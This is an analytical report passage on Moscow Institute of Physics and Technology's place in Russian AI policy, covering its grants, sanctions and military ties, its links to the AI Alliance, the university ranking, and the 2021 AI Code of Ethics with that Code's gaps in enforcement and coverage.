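MIPT's closest competitors, HSE, ITMO, Skoltech and Innopolis, won grants in the same two waves and on the same terms, as did the Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming. The list in HSE's *AI Research Centre* shows only one newcomer in 2025, Moscow State University. There were 19 applicants that year, barely half as many as in 2021. The six repeat winners may be the strongest institutions, but an institution that has already held a grant also has the staff, partners and paperwork to win another.

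Their plans differ more than their budgets do:

- Skoltech is building a set of AI agents to help engineers, from finding data to checking technical drawings. It hopes to cut design costs by up to 30%.
- ITMO wants to automate the making of multi-agent systems. It has 340 million rubles from Sberbank, the oil company Tatneft and an industry association, and counts 22 industrial partners since 2021.
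- HSE is looking for cheaper ways to train, adapt and run large models, which makes sense in a country short of chips.

Skoltech claims to lead Russia in papers at A* conferences. MIPT's five such papers in 2022 are too few to challenge that claim, though one year is weak evidence. MIPT published more than 2,200 papers across all subjects in 2024, but computer science is one of its weaker fields by journal rank. MIPT reports that only 17% of its computer science papers were in the top quartile and half were in the bottom quartile. In the physical sciences, the shares were 35% and 20%. The comparison is a little unfair to computer scientists, who publish much of their work in conference proceedings that score badly in journal rankings.

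Political backing is harder to measure. MIPT says Chernyshenko praised its robots in a speech at Russia's main AI conference in 2024, but he has publicly supported all the winners. HSE's role in monitoring the strategy is a more useful advantage. Moscow State University was not part of the first wave. In 2021 it ran its own competition for young AI researchers with a foundation called Intellect, and it says 66 people applied. In April 2026 it opened a faculty of AI, a more permanent commitment than a two-year grant.

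MIPT has more influence over the federal project on drone technology than over the federal AI project. It drafted the drone project's research programme, 37 technical specifications and the method for scoring bids. The project's head approved 33 of the specifications. No university has a comparable documented role in the AI competitions, where government offices and expert panels set the terms.

### Sanctions, partners and equipment

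In August 2022, the United States put MIPT under blocking sanctions, which freeze any assets it has there and bar Americans from dealing with it. The State Department cited military grounds, including MIPT's work on drones for the Russian armed forces.

MIPT's own reports show close ties to the military. The university lists the state defence order among its main sources of research money and describes software for testing the control of aircraft weapons with optical homing heads. Its annual report mentions successful trials of drones that monitor the sea for the Northern Fleet and in the Black Sea. The AI research-centre grants did not necessarily pay for any of this, but the same university, and sometimes the same kind of technology, serves both the federal AI project and the military.

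The effects of these sanctions are hard to separate from those of export controls and boycotts that affect Russia as a whole. Zhilokov told the KBSU seminar that Russia has had limited or no access to foreign technologies since 2022, but he also saw an opportunity for universities to develop and sell replacements. SAPFIR acknowledges that Russia has no AI chips of its own, that imports are difficult and that its discoveries therefore lag behind the world's. It adds that most A* conferences restrict Russian scientists, which is a problem for a programme that counts papers at those conferences. SAPFIR also says that some Russian initiatives are slowing research, including those to require certification for every AI model and a 70-day approval before foreigners can join Russian AI studies.

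MIPT's foreign partnerships have shifted towards China. In 2024 it signed 18 agreements with foreign universities and research organisations, ten of them Chinese. One partner was the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. The non-Chinese partners that year came from Belarus, Uzbekistan, Brazil, Egypt and India, whereas the NTI centre's early partners included Amazon and German organisations.

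In November 2026, MIPT's Institute of AI set up a centre that helps companies choose computing hardware and adapt their neural networks to it, with a focus on Chinese graphics chips, according to CNews (*В ИИИ МФТИ создан центр экспертизы для внедрения ИИ на китайском вычислительном оборудовании*, 2026). Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another maker's can take considerable work. Companies that can no longer easily buy from Nvidia may well pay MIPT to do this work.

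## How is MIPT tied to the AI Alliance and the 2021 Code of Ethics?

MIPT works closely with several companies in the AI Alliance but does not appear to be a member. It was among the first organisations to sign the Code of Ethics, on 26 October 2021. An analyst from one of its research centres heads the group that evaluates how well signatories follow the Code. There is no documented evidence that MIPT staff helped write the Code.

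### The AI Alliance

The AI Alliance was founded in 2019. As the association foreseen in paragraph 54 of the strategy, it can propose amendments and help monitor progress. The Alliance's site lists six founders: Sberbank, Yandex, Mail.ru Group (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, Gazprom Neft and the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund.

Later members come mostly from heavy industry, farming and banking. Skoltech (2024) names the property developer Samolet, the fertiliser maker Uralchem, the food producer Rusagro, the petrochemical company Sibur and the steelmaker Severstal. Financial University (2026) adds Alfa-Bank, Norilsk Nickel and the cybersecurity firm Kaspersky.

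Sberbank has the leading role in the Alliance, and the bank's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, chairs the supervisory board. The Alliance is also close to the government, which it lobbies on the national AI strategy and the federal AI project. According to AI Alliance Russia's *Valeria Vorobyova appointed Director of the AI Alliance* (2025), Vorobyova had headed a department at the economy ministry since 2022, where she oversaw both.

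In AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism* (2026), Vedyakhin claims an important role for the Alliance in drafting Russia's AI bill. He also says the heads of member companies belong to the president's AI body. Gref's seat on the presidential commission is consistent with this, but the claim about the bill is the Alliance's own account.

No published list of the Alliance's members includes MIPT or any other university, and the Alliance describes its mission in terms of "corporate members". In February 2024, it set up a separate Science Council for scientists, led by Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development. It chose research supervisors whose students had published at major AI conferences. Skoltech's announcement names eight people, including three of its own researchers, and describes none of them as MIPT staff. The academic partners for MERA, the Alliance's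 test for Russian language models, are Skoltech and HSE.

MIPT still has contact with the Alliance's leaders. In June 2026, MIPT's rector, Livanov, and managers from Yandex and Alfa-Bank spoke on a panel about AI in education that Vorobyova moderated.

### MIPT's ties to the companies

MIPT's working relationships are with individual companies, and some are older than the Alliance. Sberbank and Gazprom Neft joined the consortium of the NTI centre that opened in 2018. The centre's slides list Gazprom Neft as a possible participant in its project on drones that survey land and water. Sberbank later became the industrial partner for MIPT's 2021 research grant.

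The social network VKontakte opened an AI development centre at MIPT in September 2019, Bendett reported. VKontakte belonged to Mail.ru Group, one of the Alliance's founders.

Other ties come from people who hold more than one job. Alexander Panov directs both MIPT's Centre for Cognitive Modelling and a laboratory at the AI institute AIRI, according to the Moskva news agency. AIRI's director, Ivan Oseledets, sits on the Alliance's Science Council. Such overlaps are normal in Russian AI. Another council member, Alexander Gasnikov, was simultaneously a Skoltech researcher, a professor at HSE and the rector of Innopolis University. MIPT's absence from the council therefore probably matters less than it seems.

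### The university ranking

Since 2023 the Alliance has ranked universities every year on how well they train AI specialists. The 2026 ranking uses four groups of criteria, according to MEPhI: employers' demand for graduates, the relevance of the teaching, the learning environment, and partnerships with outside organisations. It combines the science ministry's open data with an employer survey, which more than 140 companies answered in 2026. In 2024 the main criterion was what graduates earned within a year of leaving, according to India Education Diary's *UrFU Leads the Way in Training the Next Generation of AI Specialists*.

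AI Alliance Russia (2025) ranked MIPT in the A+ group "once again", together with ITMO, so MIPT must have been there in at least one of the ranking's first two years. Only HSE ranked higher in 2025, in a new A++ group. In 2026 the Alliance named the top five as HSE, MIPT, ITMO, Bauman Moscow State Technical University and Moscow State University, which puts MIPT second if the list is in order of merit.

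This is good evidence that employers want MIPT's graduates, but weaker evidence of teaching quality, because MIPT is so selective that its graduates would probably earn high salaries anyway. The companies behind the ranking also have an interest in the result. Universities gain points for partnerships with business, and MIPT designed its AI360 degree with two of the Alliance's founders.

Small differences in the ranking probably mean little. MEPhI rose two groups in a single year, from B to B++, and teaching rarely improves that fast. The count of admissions to AI programmes at the ranked universities also jumped, from just over 5,000 in 2023 to more than 35,000 in 2024, which suggests that the Alliance changed its definition of an AI programme.

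### Who wrote the Code of Ethics, and who signed it

In December 2020 Putin told the AI industry to write its own code of ethics. TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics by end of 2021* lists the Alliance, the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development as the code's authors. More than 500 experts took part in discussions and submitted over 300 proposals.

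Before the 2021 code, only Sberbank, Yandex and the software firm ABBYY had AI ethics rules, according to the business daily Kommersant (2021). Vedyakhin said at the signing that Sberbank had contributed "considerably", AI Alliance Russia reported.

HSE University says its experts took an active part in the drafting and names one of them, Ruslan Ibragimov, its director of legal research. Kommersant quotes a Ruslan Ibragimov as a vice-president of MTS, one of the Alliance's founders. It seems very likely that they are the same person. HSE mentions MIPT only as a signatory. The 500 experts probably included some from MIPT, but nobody has named them.

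Eighteen organisations signed the Code on the first day, and MIPT is fifteenth on an early list of signatories. The others included the six founders of the Alliance, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and the telecoms company Rostelecom. All six winners of the first AI research centre grants also signed, in the month they won.

There is no evidence that signing the Code was a condition of the grants, but the winners had good reasons to sign. Chernyshenko, whose expert group had chosen them, was the Code's main advocate in government, and the Code allows the state to consider adherence when it gives support.

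### Who oversees it

Each signatory should appoint an ethics officer within two months. The officers meet at least once a year and elect a Commission, whose members serve two-year terms. The Commission must balance members from business with members from science and public organisations. The Alliance acts as its secretariat. In July 2024 the officers re-elected Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank as chairman, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024).

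The Commission's rules allow it to ask signatories for information and to propose that a supervisory council exclude those who break the Code. An excluded organisation loses its place on the public register but faces no fine or other penalty. The Commission does not consider how ministries, courts, regulators or the central bank apply the Code.

MIPT is involved through Andrey Kuleshov. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* describes him as an analyst at MIPT's Center for Applied AI Systems, which MIPT created for its 2021 grant. He sits on the Commission and heads its working group on how effectively signatories carry out the Code. The group writes guidance for ethics officers, sets the criteria for compliance and assesses the results.

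It is less clear how far Kuleshov represents MIPT. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* names MIPT as his employer in the member lists of two working groups, but names the Center for Global IT Cooperation in the list of Commission members. He may have two jobs or have moved. One of those groups also lists a Maria Sigova under MIPT, possibly because of a translation error.

The Alliance's White Paper on AI ethics, by Neznamov, Krainov and colleagues (2025), answers more than 40 ethical questions. Its contributors include four people with posts at HSE and two from ITMO, but only one, Kuleshov, from MIPT. In 2024 HSE also adopted its own declaration on the ethical use of AI (HSE University, *Ethics and Trusted AI*). MIPT does not seem to have published anything similar.

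### What a signatory accepts

The Code mixes duties, which use the word "must", with recommendations. The difference matters, because some of the most important points are only recommendations.

| Subject | What the Code contains | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-centred design | Treat people and their rights and freedoms as the highest value | Must |
| Safety | Do not let anyone use AI to harm life, health, property or the environment | Must |
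| Data | Obey privacy law, protect personal data, and use representative data from lawful sources | Must |
| Responsibility | Never hand moral choices to AI; a person or legal entity answers for all consequences | Must |
| Risk assessment | Assess social effects and the impact on human rights | Recommended |
| Disclosure | Tell users they are dealing with AI where rights or critical areas of life are at stake, and let them stop | Recommended |
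| Strong AI | Work together to identify how people might create it and to prevent threats | Recommended |

Signatories of the Code must check that their algorithms and data do not lead to *deliberate* discrimination. This requirement does not cover unintended bias, which is the usual problem. Krainov told a forum in 2021 that biased decisions often come from patterns in the data that the developer cannot see, as when a model infers someone's nationality from a name or phone number. For such cases, the Code only recommends tools that detect bias.

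The article on strong AI is headed "control of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI repeatedly improving itself, but it sets no limit on self-improvement and no test for when a system has become dangerous. Its firmest sentence puts the use of strong AI under state control, without naming an agency.

The signatories may not have thought the matter was urgent. Igor Pivovarov, chief analyst at MIPT's AI centre, told the same forum that strong AI was several decades away. Anna Serebryanikova, who headed the Big Data Association, expected it in seven to ten years, which now looks like the better estimate. An official from the defence ministry wanted "guaranteed control" over such research.

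### A test case: TopicNet

TopicNet, the NTI centre's software for sorting contact-centre conversations and bank customers' purchases, shows how the Code might work in practice. The project predates the Code. Its plans also included tools for checking the quality of contact-centre work.

The code's data rules apply most directly. Call transcripts and card payments contain a lot of personal information, so MIPT and the bank would have to protect this data and show that they had obtained it lawfully. Russian law already requires much of this.

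Disclosing the use of AI adds little. A customer who talks to a human operator while software sorts the transcript is not really interacting with AI, so the bank could probably choose not to mention the software. The Commission also opposes a universal duty to disclose.

Discrimination is the hardest part. Purchases can reveal a customer's religion, health or family situation, and software that groups customers by spending could give some of them worse offers without anyone intending it. The Code's binding rule would not cover such unintended discrimination, and it also exempts openly declared rules that treat groups of users differently.

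Alexander Tormasov, then rector of Innopolis University, proposed attaching a set of tests to every claim that a system is ethical. His example was a loan algorithm that must give the same answer whatever the applicant's sex or nationality. MIPT could run a similar test on TopicNet by changing those details in a customer's record and checking whether the result changes.

MIPT would be responsible as the developer and the bank as the operator. If a quality tool gave a contact-centre worker a poor rating that affected her job, a manager should be able to overrule the rating.

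### The case for a voluntary code

The strongest argument for a code over a law is speed. The code was signed ten months after Putin's instruction, and a law on the same subjects would almost certainly have taken longer. In his Kommersant interview, Chernyshenko called self-regulation a more flexible alternative to strict state rules and said it could lower the risk of mistakes in areas where the state could not yet impose firm rules.

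Industry representatives made a similar case. Andrzej Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft thought companies should first work with the Code for a while, and that making it compulsory would destroy everything good in it. Krainov argued that ethical conduct benefits companies because users' trust is their most valuable asset.

Ibragimov argued that the Code's rules could gain legal weight without a vote in parliament if enough companies follow them, because Russian law recognises business custom as one of its sources.

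### The case against

Arshavsky and Krainov, who both support the Code, described how signing it helps a company's image. Arshavsky called signing a kind of advertising campaign, "in a good sense", and Krainov said the Code let companies tell the public that "we are good". One of the best arguments against the Code is that a company can get this benefit by signing, whether or not it changes anything afterwards.

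The companies also oversee themselves. They helped write the rules, a Sberbank manager chairs the Commission, and their association runs the Commission's office. An outside regulator would have less reason to be lenient with Sberbank, though it might not know the technology as well.

ABBYY's Olga Minaeva wanted binding requirements in sensitive fields such as medicine. She suggested requiring state companies in those fields to work only with developers who had adopted the Code and followed it. Her proposal would keep the Code's text flexible, but developers who didn't comply could lose those companies' business.

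For MIPT, the Code's biggest gap is military work, because it covers only civilian systems. A drone system that monitors an oil company's land falls under the Code, but a similar system that monitors the sea for the Northern Fleet does not. MIPT can therefore be a signatory in good standing even though the Code doesn't apply to some of its most dangerous technology. Many civilian AI codes in other countries also leave out weapons, but the omission matters more at a university with such close ties to the armed forces.

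### Signatures, enforcement and the coming law

Chernyshenko hoped for 100 signatories by the end of 2021. There were about 30 that November, and the hundredth seems to have joined only in 2022. The number then grew faster, reaching more than 380 by July 2024 and 1,294 by April 2026. MIPT was still on the list in November 2024.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's influence. About a third of the 2026 total, 423 organisations, joined together at one technology congress. The signatories also include a puppet theatre and a planetarium in Volgograd. They can sign because the Code is open to users of AI as well as developers, but their promises do little to make AI safer.

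There is no public record of the Commission excluding a signatory for breaking the Code. Its public work consists of recommendations on subjects such as driverless cars and algorithmic transparency, awards, and signing ceremonies. It may settle complaints privately, but a careless company has little to fear from an enforcement system that has not publicly punished anyone in more than four years.

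Alliance members have since added voluntary declarations on responsible exports and generative AI, and the Alliance has presented a separate code for medicine. None of these replaces the 2021 Code, which remains non-binding. The AI bill could partly replace it if the bill sets penalties or covers state bodies. Vedyakhin describes the Alliance's contribution to the bill as a consolidated position on behalf of business and does not mention universities.
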